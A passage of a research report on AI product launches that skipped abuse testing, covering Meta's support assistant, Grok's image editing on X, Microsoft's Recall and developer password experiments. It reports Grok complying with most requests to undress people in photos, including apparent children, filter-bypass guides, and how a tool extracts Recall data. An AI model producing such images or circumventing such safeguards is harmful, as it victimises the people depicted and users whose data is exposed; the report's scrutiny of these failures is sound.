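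Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one reason for Meta's push to move faster. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said the company judged product teams partly on how quickly they launched, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic and thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI in its reviews, with humans checking it.

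In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. People Matters reports that he also said human judgement would remain critical for "novel and complex issues". Meta announced its test of the support assistant about six weeks later.

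The order of events suggests, but doesn't show, that the changes caused the breach. The changes affected privacy and integrity reviews, which covered matters such as personal data, harm to minors and misleading content. A company can cut these reviews without cutting security testing, which is separate work, although the two overlap. One employee close to the reviews told NPR, "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong", which fairly describes writing abuse cases. EPIC, a US privacy group that criticised the automation, likewise argued that a risk assessment should consider unintended and unexpected uses.

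An AI system that can reset passwords for people who aren't logged in sounds novel and complex, so if Meta followed its stated policy, human reviewers probably looked at the assistant and either missed the problem or trusted other software to check the address. If the product team only filled in the questionnaire, the outcome would have depended on whether the questions covered impersonation. Meta hasn't said which of these happened. Its March announcement says it is "rigorously testing each of these AI systems", but this refers to systems for finding scams and illegal content, not the support assistant.

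No public document shows whether anyone at Meta considered this abuse case before launch. Ignorance, lack of time or an overruled warning could each explain the launch. Meta's mention of a separate code path could also point to a simpler mistake, in which the teams behind the assistant and the recovery software each assumed that the other's system checked addresses. Some organisations in the 2020 interviews trusted their suppliers in a similar way.

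A court case or official inquiry could reveal the internal records that would settle the question. As of early December 2026, no court case or inquiry about these takeovers appears to have become public.

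## Grok's image editing on X, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added image editing by its chatbot, Grok, to X, the social network Musk also controls. Safety staff at X had foreseen how people would abuse the feature, but the company released it anyway. By early January, people were using it to sexualise photographs of real people, including children.

Much of what outsiders know about the decisions behind the launch comes from Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Several of the most important claims come from two people each, and some sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. Musk and the two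 companies didn't answer detailed questions.

### From launch to restrictions

A user could ask Grok in a few words to alter someone's photo, and the Grok account would post the result on X. Other websites already made fake nudes, but Grok was part of a social network with a huge audience. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that this let the images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. Many victims said X ignored their reports and left the images up (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

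The first restriction came on 9 January 2026, when Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, which removed the feature from most users. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service". In theory, the restriction also made abusers easier to identify, because X had their card details. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details, and that identifying someone afterwards does not stop the model from making the image. The writer Ashley St. Clair, one of the people targeted, said many of the accounts attacking her were already verified.

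Later in January, X said it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal. xAI promised the same for the separate Grok app, but the Post found that US users could still make the images in the app after the announcement. According to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Katten, the British communications regulator Ofcom has confirmed that X took steps to stop people from using the Grok account to make intimate images.

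Five months later, some of the material was still online. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) cites an investigation by Wired, which found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Some of those images may date from before the restrictions, so they don't prove that the new filters failed. But guides to bypassing the filters were also circulating publicly.

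### How many images Grok made

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, spent 24 hours in early January analysing the images that the Grok account posted to X. She counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85% of everything the account produced. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

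| | Oh | Centre for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 24 hours | 11 days |
| What it covers | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images posted by the Grok account | Sexualised images generated by Grok |
| Images an hour | About 6,700 | About 11,400 |
| Images that appear to show children | No figure | About 23,000 |

The Centre's hourly figure is its total divided by the 264 hours in its period. It is 1.7 times Oh's, but Oh's single day may not have been typical, and the two categories aren't the same. Neither total gives the number of victims, because some images may have shown invented people or users who edited their own photos, and one person could appear in hundreds.

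Oh also found that the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Her count for Grok included suggestive images as well as undressing ones, so comparing the two figures probably overstates the gap. The gap would still be very large even if only a tenth of Grok's images were comparable.

People have stated the figure for children with more certainty as they repeat it. The Centre estimated the number of sexualised images that appear to depict children, and its figure could be too high or too low. Some of those images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Yet Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His denial doesn't address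 the whole accusation, because an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

### What the companies knew

Two of the Post's sources said X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. The abuse was also visible outside the company by June 2025, six months before the launch, when a post on X pointing out that Grok would undress women in photos got more than 27 million views.

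Someone who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If that is right, a tester who made the request twice would have had about a 99% chance of seeing Grok comply at least once. The estimate is one person's impression of an earlier version, but the failure was clearly common enough to find without thousands of tests.

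Staff had also spotted a weakness in X's existing defences. X mostly found child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. An image that Grok had just made wouldn't be in any database, so it wouldn't automatically trigger a warning. The new feature therefore bypassed this control without anyone having to attack it.

So ignorance can't explain the launch, at least for the company as a whole. It's less clear what happened to the warnings. Some reached X's management, which suggests that managers overruled or ignored them. But the feature belonged to two organisations, and the people who understood abuse on X weren't building Grok. X's safety teams had trouble working out which xAI team to contact, so other warnings may never have reached the people who could act on them.

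xAI also had very few people to do the work. Its AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to two sources, while rivals such as OpenAI had dozens on similar teams. That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon, so image abuse may have been mainly the responsibility of others. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December, the month of the launch. After the scandal, xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

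The abuse case could have been written in one sentence: "a user asks Grok to undress someone in a photo, and Grok posts the result." Two consenting adults on the team could have tested it with their own photos. Testing whether Grok would sexualise children is harder, since making such images is a crime in many countries, even to check a filter. But if Grok had sexualised the adults' photos, nobody would have had good grounds to trust it to refuse with a child's.

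No public record shows whether anyone ran such a test on the version released in December. A test might not have changed much, because it would mainly have confirmed what the safety staff were already saying.

Musk instead said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes make it do something unexpected, and that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. This explanation may be true of some images, but it fits badly with the image worker's account, in which Grok usually did what people plainly asked. Musk also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which puts the responsibility on users. xAI sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" when Nolan asked for comment.

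### The engineer's lawsuit

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in California. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety as it developed Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025 before a planned safety presentation to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). The suit also names SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026.

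The lawsuit is weaker evidence about the image tools than its timing suggests. Kim left about three months before the December launch, and eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) mentions warnings about discrimination and information on weapons rather than edited photos. Kim's main accusations are against Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, rather than Musk. The American Bazaar reports that he accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and putting rapid development first. These are one side's allegations in a dispute over a dismissal. If a court upholds them, they would support the Post's account of a company where people who raised risks were largely ignored.

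### Growth as a motive

The Post reported unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure. Two people said Musk repeatedly used meetings to promote "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but it had changed that rule by summer 2025. It also released AI companions with instructions to hold users' attention, partly through sexual talk.

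Grok had long trailed far behind ChatGPT in the app rankings. From 1 to 19 January 2026, its average daily downloads were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Musk boasted that Grok was reaching number one in one country after another. It is impossible to say how much of this came from the image tools, because Musk was also promoting a new model and the scandal gave Grok worldwide publicity. SpaceX describes "intense competition for user attention" among AI apps in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, and says that Grok's downloads can also fall sharply.

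SpaceX later set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in litigation, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into the images, and said this had happened before. Economists have modelled how a company that expects to gain users immediately and pay the costs later has a reason to release first.

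Commercial pressure may not be the whole explanation. Musk had marketed Grok as edgy from the beginning, and seems to have wanted a permissive chatbot for its own sake. Even in January, he said that Grok's adult setting in the US would allow some nudity of imaginary adults. The Post has strong evidence of the push for engagement and the looser rules on sexual content, but its evidence about the launch itself is weaker. Nobody has produced a document showing that someone asked for time to test the editing tools and was refused because of a deadline.

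Vergnolle is more certain and argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value", which includes both the commercial and the cultural motive. On market value, Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect, but have not proven, that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value.

### Two legal duties to assess the risk first

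The EU and the UK already required X to assess the risk of abuse before launching the feature.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on very large platforms, defined as those that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026) describes these duties in *Digital Services Act*. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess "systemic risks" from its design, from "related systems" or from the way people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to children and gender-based violence. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds, and Article 42 covers reporting.

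Platforms make this assessment every year, but AI features can change faster than that. The Act therefore also requires a separate assessment before a platform deploys a function that would have a critical impact on its risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission is investigating whether X carried out this separate assessment for Grok and sent the Commission the report before deployment. The Commission is also investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks.

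Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act similarly requires services where users share content with each other to assess the risk of illegal content. Katten explains that they must update the assessment before making any significant change to the service. Letting every account holder edit photos of strangers looks like such a change. The duty took effect on 16 March 2025, about nine months before the launch.

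Britain's Online Safety Act treats AI content that users share on a social network like anything else they post. A chatbot that interacts with only one user at a time can fall outside the Act if it also doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. By building Grok into X, xAI brought the feature more clearly under the Act and made it available to more people.

Neither duty requires a company to test its own feature adversarially. X could have met the formal requirement with a written analysis alone, although an honest analysis would have been hard to write without mentioning what its safety teams had said. Some other mandates require a particular method, such as threat modelling.

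### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026, and the Commission opened its own two weeks later. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced the EU case, saying it would determine whether X had treated the rights of Europeans "as collateral damage of its service", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

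| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 26 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Main duties at issue | Articles 34, 35 and 42 | Section 9 and the duties on illegal content |
| Position in early December 2026 | Open, with no preliminary finding announced | Open, with no provisional notice |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

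Ofcom has narrowed its case to concentrate on illegal content, including the duty to assess risk, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It had also been examining whether X kept children away from pornography, and discovered that some accounts without age checks could still reach such material under specific conditions. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding, saying the problem wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom plans another update before the end of the year.

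The Commission has said less. Its next step would be a preliminary finding, followed by X's reply and a final decision, although Peers notes that a platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted remedies from X in July 2026, but these concerned infringements for which X had already been fined €120 million in late 2025. According to eucrim, that case concerned duties unrelated to Grok's images, including giving researchers access to public data and keeping a searchable record of advertisements.

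### What X left out of its risk reports

Vergnolle checked X's annual risk reports and found that none of the three mentioned or assessed Grok. X has used Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Timing therefore doesn't explain why the reports omit Grok itself, though X might fairly say that the December editing tools arrived too late to be assessed in them.

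The more likely defence is that Grok is a separate product. xAI makes it, people can use it in its own app, and the annual reports concern X. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or one of its "related systems". On that reading, X had to include Grok in the reports.

The disagreement matters beyond X because if a platform can decide that a risky feature belongs to somebody else, it can leave the feature most likely to cause harm out of its self-assessment. But a large platform depends on hundreds of outside systems, and nobody could assess them all in depth. A sensible test might be whether people can use the function without leaving the platform and whether its output appears there. Grok's image editing clearly meets both conditions. However, Vergnolle's full study isn't yet published,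 and the Commission, and perhaps the courts, will decide what "related systems" covers.

A second problem is that even when a company has assessed a risk, new features can make the rating outdated. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but judged its controls adequate and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". That rating could have been defensible when the main danger was people sharing images already held in a database, but not once the network had a tool that made new ones. This is the practical argument for a fresh assessment before each major launch.

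### A duty enforced after the harm

The laws required X to assess the risk beforehand, but both regulators opened their cases only after the images had spread. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of sexual deepfakes of women in the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise the EU's rules for acting only after the harm is done and for relying on victims to report it. They also object that the strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm they studied appears on small sites. That last criticism doesn't fit Grok well, because X is one of the largest platforms and the strongest duties applied to it but didn't prevent the abuse.

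Slow enforcement is one reason to doubt that such duties deter anyone. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly. It had opened that investigation 31 months earlier, in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, a preliminary finding on Grok would arrive around August 2028, though one case is a poor basis for a forecast. Still, a product manager deciding whether to delay a launch by a month might reasonably expect someone else to have to deal with a possible fine in 2028.

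Regulators need some of that time to collect documents, judge whether an assessment was good enough and let the company answer. A missing assessment should be much quicker to deal with. The Commission could have checked in December whether X had sent it a report on Grok before deployment, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. X could still have argued that the editing tools didn't have a "critical impact" on its risks, but it would have had to do so before the images appeared.

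Pressure after the event led X to make some changes. X limited the feature to paying users one day after the Commission ordered it to preserve its internal documents on Grok, and it fixed its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. The restriction to paying users is hard to credit to regulators alone, because X also faced public outrage and three US senators were urging Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores.

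Judging the legal duties by this episode is also biased, because newspapers would have had nothing to report if another company had assessed a similar feature, found the same danger and quietly dropped it. The Grok case shows that a legal duty can fail at a company whose own staff had already given the warning, but how often the same duty works elsewhere is unknown.

Lawmakers have responded partly with new rules. An EU ban on apps for making sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, as Euronews' *Σε ισχύ η απαγόρευση της ΕΕ για εφαρμογές σεξουαλικών deepfake τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) reports. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. One advantage of a ban over a duty to assess is that a regulator can look at what a tool does without first judging a company's paperwork.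 Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before enforcing the ones it had.

Ofcom has used its formal powers to gather what it calls "an extensive amount of information" from X. If Ofcom publishes its evidence, outsiders may learn whether anyone tested the editing tools for abuse before their release.

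## Microsoft's Recall, 2024 to the present

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so people can search for anything they have seen on their PC. Microsoft planned to release it in June 2024, but security researchers got hold of an early copy and found that malicious software could easily steal the data Recall saved. Microsoft withdrew the feature five days before the release date and released a redesigned version ten months later. Researchers can therefore compare the design Microsoft was about to release with the one it released after much more testing, which they can't do for Meta's assistant or Grok.

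### What the first version saved

In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont described how Recall worked. It took a snapshot, used AI software to read the words in it, and wrote them to a database in the user's folder. Someone who half remembered a web page could find the snapshot by typing a few words. All of this happened on the PC, and Microsoft never received the snapshots. When an interviewer suggested that some people might find this creepy, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that it was "all being done locally", according to the transcript in sdw.space's *Microsoft Recalled*.

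Storing the snapshots locally keeps them from Microsoft, but not from malware already on the PC. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the owner runs. Beaumont found that a program could then read the Recall database as plain text without administrator rights, and that a second account on the same PC could read it too.

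Criminals already use infostealers, programs that automatically collect saved passwords from large numbers of PCs. Beaumont ran a ready-made one on a PC with Recall. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had already taken the Recall data. Several days of activity compressed to about 90 kilobytes, so an attacker could copy months of it in seconds. Beaumont was using unreleased software on a PC without the AI chip that Recall officially needs, but a different chip would probably not have changed who could read the file.

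Someone whose Recall database is stolen can't take back months of private messages the way they could change a stolen password. The database even kept messages that the user had deleted or that were supposed to disappear. The people who sent those messages might never have heard of Recall. Schneier's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* notes that the private messaging app Signal later blocked it.

Microsoft knew about at least one of the risks, since it warned in an FAQ quoted by Beaumont that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers". The larger weakness was in ordinary file storage rather than in the AI model, so finding it required no skill with prompts. Testing one abuse case, in which malware on the PC copies the Recall database, would have been enough to reveal it.

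### From announcement to release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main attraction of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers with chips for running AI. It planned to release the feature on 18 June, when the first of these PCs went on sale. Microsoft called the release a preview, but Recall would have been on unless buyers turned it off during setup.

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, published on 7 June 2024, promised three changes. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, users would have to prove who they were before searching it, and Windows would decrypt the snapshots only after that check. Microsoft had 11 days to do the work. Warren reports in *Microsoft's embarrassing Recall* that PC makers already had the final Windows software. Moreau, a software maker, doubted that Microsoft could finish in time and told Dark Reading that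 in software "things don't happen that fast" (*Microsoft Modifies 'Recall' AI Feature Amid Privacy, Security Failings*).

On 13 June Microsoft dropped the planned release date and said Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members try unfinished versions of Windows. Piltch reported in *Gone but not forgotten Recall feature disappears from latest Windows Insider builds* that Britain's data protection regulator had by then announced an investigation. The new PCs went on sale without Recall.

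The preview Microsoft had promised in "the coming weeks" took five months to arrive. Microsoft described a redesigned version in September and postponed the preview again in October to "refine the experience", according to Engadget's *Microsoft is rolling out its controversial Recall feature to Windows Insiders* (2025). Insiders got it on 22 November, the date of Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), and PCs with AMD and Intel chips followed two weeks later. Microsoft released Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, again as an opt-in feature, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

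### Secrecy before the announcement

Microsoft's statement of 13 June confirms that it had planned to release Recall without giving it to Insiders first. The reasons are less certain, because the journalists who reported them mostly don't name their sources.

Windows Central's *A PR disaster* (2024), an opinion piece by Zac Bowden, reports that even Microsoft employees had to apply to a restricted programme to try Recall, and that it was hard to get into. Bowden says Microsoft kept the feature secret partly because it wanted Recall to sell new PCs, which would have been awkward if Insiders had shown that it worked well on their old ones. Microsoft also wanted a big reveal on 20 May. Bowden states both motives as fact without giving a source. However, Bowden had revealed Recall's existence in December 2023, five months before the announcement, so the sources were probably well placed.

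If Bowden is right, the commercial pressure was to keep Recall a surprise, which is different from the pressure of a tight deadline. Microsoft may have had months in which outsiders could have examined the feature, and chose not to let them.

A few security researchers among thousands of Insiders would have been enough to find the problem, even though much of what Insiders contribute concerns convenience. Endicott, in *These new Windows Recall features are hidden in the latest build*, gives the example of opening Recall on a home screen instead of having it take a new snapshot each time. Beaumont had been working with the software for only about a week, and the findings were online by 1 June, when Willison (2024) linked to them in *1st June 2024*, 12 days after the announcement.

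Secrecy also can't fully explain a lack of adversarial testing, since a company can have its own staff attack a secret product or hire outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Microsoft employed people whose job was this kind of testing. Its post of 7 June mentions "early internal testing", but only to describe which uses people liked and which apps they chose to exclude, which sounds like functional testing.

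Accounts of what Microsoft knew differ. Warren reported that Microsoft had built Recall before its wider security overhaul began in late 2023, later found some of the security problems itself, and spent the months before the launch developing and testing changes. Warren doesn't identify the sources for this. In *Recall Recalled*, an analyst's commentary, Cherry (2024) concluded from how bad the result was that Microsoft appeared to have developed Recall without any security review. If Warren's sources are right, that conclusion goes too far. But their version is hardly better for Microsoft, because it means the company knew about some of the flaws and still intended to release Recall on 18 June.

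Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives on the day the company withdrew Recall. He said Microsoft had often made the mistake of "relying almost too much on the security experts" instead of making security part of everyone's job. He then gave Recall as an example of a feature whose creators needed to think about security themselves. His explanation would make the failure one of unclear responsibility, as in some of the 2020 interviews, but a president under questioning has reasons to offer a general lesson rather than say who decided what.

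### The two designs compared

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (27 September 2024) describes the redesign in detail. The redesign's main addition is an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that the rest of Windows can't read, even with administrator rights. The table compares this version with the version that Beaumont examined and Microsoft first documented.

| Control | First design, May 2024 | Redesign, September 2024 |
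|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On unless the user turns it off | Off unless the user turns it on; the user can also remove it |
| Stored text | Plain text to programs running after login | Always encrypted, with keys that a security chip protects |
| Decryption | When the user logs in to Windows | Inside the enclave, after a separate identity check |
| Opening Recall | No separate identity check | Face or fingerprint, with a PIN as a fallback; access times out |
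| Passwords and card numbers | No filter | Filter on by default |
| Excluding a website | Works only in Microsoft's Edge browser | Works in all supported browsers |
| Attack testing | None made public | Months of tests by a Microsoft team, plus tests by an outside firm |

Some of these changes, including the new default, the identity check and the encryption, were already in the plan of 7 June. The enclave, the filter and the outside tests appear only in the September post, so they are the most likely to have resulted from the extra months. Even that isn't certain, because Microsoft had reportedly begun work on some of the fixes before anyone complained, and it may not have announced everything it was building.

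The default setting may matter more than the cryptography. Malware can't steal snapshots from someone who never turned Recall on, and under the first plan many people would have left it running without much thought. Businesses were exposed too, since Beaumont found that Microsoft had turned Recall on by default for PCs that companies manage through its Intune service. Microsoft said in June that a company's administrators could block snapshots but couldn't turn them on for an employee.

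The redesign does less to protect people from someone they live with. Privacy specialists told Beaumont they were extremely worried about domestic abuse, where a controlling partner may know the victim's passwords. A face or fingerprint check helps, and Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a guide for administrators, explains that users must set one up before they can use Recall. But a partner who knows the PIN may still be able to get in by using it as a fallback. The redesign also doesn't protect people whose messages end up in somebody else's snapshots, because only the PC's owner can choose whether to use Recall.

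### What researchers found in the later version

In December 2024, the website Tom's Hardware found that the Recall preview often saved credit card and Social Security numbers even with the new filter on. According to GeekWire, the University of Pennsylvania's security office looked at the version available in April 2025, warned of "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems, and strongly urged its administrators to disable Recall.

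Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Swiss financial company SIX, has attacked both designs. In June 2024 he released TotalRecall, a tool that copied data from the first version, and in 2026 he released TotalRecall Reloaded. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains how the newer tool works. The enclave has to release snapshots for the owner to see them, and it passes them to an ordinary Windows program for display. Hagenah found that this program has little protection against other software running under the same account. His tool inserts its own code into the program and, once the owner has passed the face or fingerprint check, requests the data through Recall's normal channels. It doesn't need administrator rights.

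The tool can keep collecting data after the owner closes Recall, according to Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. It can also take the latest screenshot or delete the whole database without an identity check. Beaumont confirmed the main finding, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*.

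Hagenah didn't break the encryption. He calls the enclave "rock solid" but wrote that the protection around it is weak.

He reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". Microsoft has a point. It had said in its September 2024 post that the display software sits outside the enclave and that the design treats it as untrusted, and malware running under the owner's account can usually read the owner's other files too.

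But Microsoft said in the same post that the time limit on access "restricts attempts by latent malware" to gain access when the owner logs in. Hagenah's tool does this, so the restriction seems weak. The two sides disagree about the threat model, particularly whether Recall should be able to stop malware running under the owner's own account. Microsoft can't easily exclude such malware, because Beaumont demonstrated that attack in 2024 and Microsoft's post lists malware among the things the enclave protects against.

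The extra time therefore led to a partial improvement in security. Malware could copy the first database at any time. It can get the full history from the redesigned version only if the owner passes an identity check, although it can prompt the owner to do so. An unexpected prompt might make some owners suspicious, but others would probably comply. Nobody appears to have measured how many thefts this would prevent. GeekWire writes that criminals already have code for stealing the snapshots, but it names no victims. Microsoft's post also doesn't say what its own testers or the outside firm found, so it's unclear whether they missed Hagenah's route or reported it and Microsoft accepted the risk.

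### Recall in late 2026

Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, according to GeekWire. In January, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered the current version a failure and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name.

Microsoft is also testing a more modest alternative to Recall called Project Pantheon. Huculak (2026) explains in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that users choose what to save and the app doesn't record their screens automatically. This removes much of the original danger, because a thief would get only what the user had picked. The app is a separate download from Microsoft's app store, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. A German news report from November, *Windows 11* (2026), says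 that Microsoft apparently plans to change Recall and then offer it more widely.

### Skipped testing or useful criticism

Microsoft's defenders can call this a success because researchers criticised an unfinished product, the company listened, and no customer received the unsafe version. Smith told the committee that because Recall hadn't launched, "we've had the time to do this right." The result was very good compared with what happened at Meta and X.

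Warren argued instead that outside researchers had forced the changes and that without them Recall would almost certainly have shipped on 18 June. Even after the criticism, Bowden expected Microsoft to release it anyway and fix the problems in an update, since only a few thousand PCs would be at risk in the first months. That prediction was wrong, but it shows how reasonable it can seem to release a product before fixing it when it has few users.

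Warren's reading fits the evidence better. Public criticism worked, but Microsoft hadn't arranged for it. Researchers could examine Recall because a preview of the next Windows version contained it and they found a way to enable it on PCs that Microsoft didn't support. A company that wanted this kind of scrutiny would have released the feature to its Insiders first, as Microsoft later did. It is still unknown whether Microsoft skipped adversarial testing altogether, though Warren's sources suggest that it did at least some. But it clearly didn't leave enough time between finding the problems and the release date to fix them.

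The lesson doesn't seem to have spread far either. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT record what people do on a Mac. According to WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (2026), it stores the data unencrypted on the computer. OpenAI may have decided that the Mac's other protections were enough, but the abuse case had been public since Beaumont's post more than two years earlier.

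Outside criticism before launch is also possible only for some products. Recall runs on the user's own PC, so a researcher with an early copy could inspect the folder. Meta's recovery assistant and Grok's image editor run on company servers, so outsiders can't test them until the companies grant access, which for most people happens on launch day.

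## Experiments on whether developers think of attackers unasked

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the developers of a vulnerable feature considered how it could be abused. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving many people the same task, mentioning security to only some of them, and counting how many in each group protect the software. Nearly all of these experiments concern ordinary software rather than AI features, although one recent study looked at developers who had AI assistants.

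### Storing passwords with and without a reminder

If a website stores passwords exactly as people type them, anyone who copies its database can read them all. The usual defence is hashing: the site runs each password through a function that is practically impossible to reverse and stores only the result. It is also good practice to add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing, so that an attacker can't crack many accounts with one precomputed list. Programmers can do both with free code libraries.

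In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the sign-up function for a university social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use, because mentioning passwords would have hinted at security. None of the second group stored the passwords securely.

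The researchers then enlarged the study to 40 students, keeping most of the original participants. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) reports that 12 of the 20 students told about security stored the passwords securely, against none of the 20 who weren't. Only two of the students who weren't told tried to. The standard was generous, since any hash counted as secure, however outdated.

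Half the students worked with Spring, a programming framework with built-in secure password storage. Seven of the ten Spring users who knew about the security requirement met it. None of the ten who didn't know about it used the feature, so the built-in protection didn't help people who hadn't considered that they might need it.

The 20 students who weren't told about security gave several reasons. Eight didn't know that hashing and salting mattered. Another eight gave answers that suggest a choice: three put functionality first, two said security wasn't part of the task, and three knew it was needed but didn't explain why they had left it out. Two had tried and failed, and two wrongly believed their code was secure. Naiakshina and colleagues warn that some students may have claimed knowledge, or ignorance, to avoid embarrassment. Even so, "nobody thought of it" seems to cover both people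 who don't know about a danger and people who know but don't see it as their job.

Six of the students told to store the passwords securely still never tried to, and all six blamed technical difficulties. Three of them also failed to build a working sign-up function.

Developers are also poor judges of what they would have done without a reminder. Of the 14 reminded students who believed they had stored the passwords securely, nine said they would have done so unasked. Only two of the 20 students who got no reminder tried to, which suggests that most of the nine were too optimistic. A company's developers could sincerely make the same mistake when they say they would have caught a problem given another week.

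### A fake company and two rates of pay

The students had a reasonable excuse, because no real person's password was at risk. Fifteen of the 28 who did not store the passwords securely said they would have stored them securely for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They built a website for the company and hired 43 people through Freelancer.com to finish the sign-up function of a social network for sports photos. They had first tried the original university task on one freelancer, who thought it was a student's homework.

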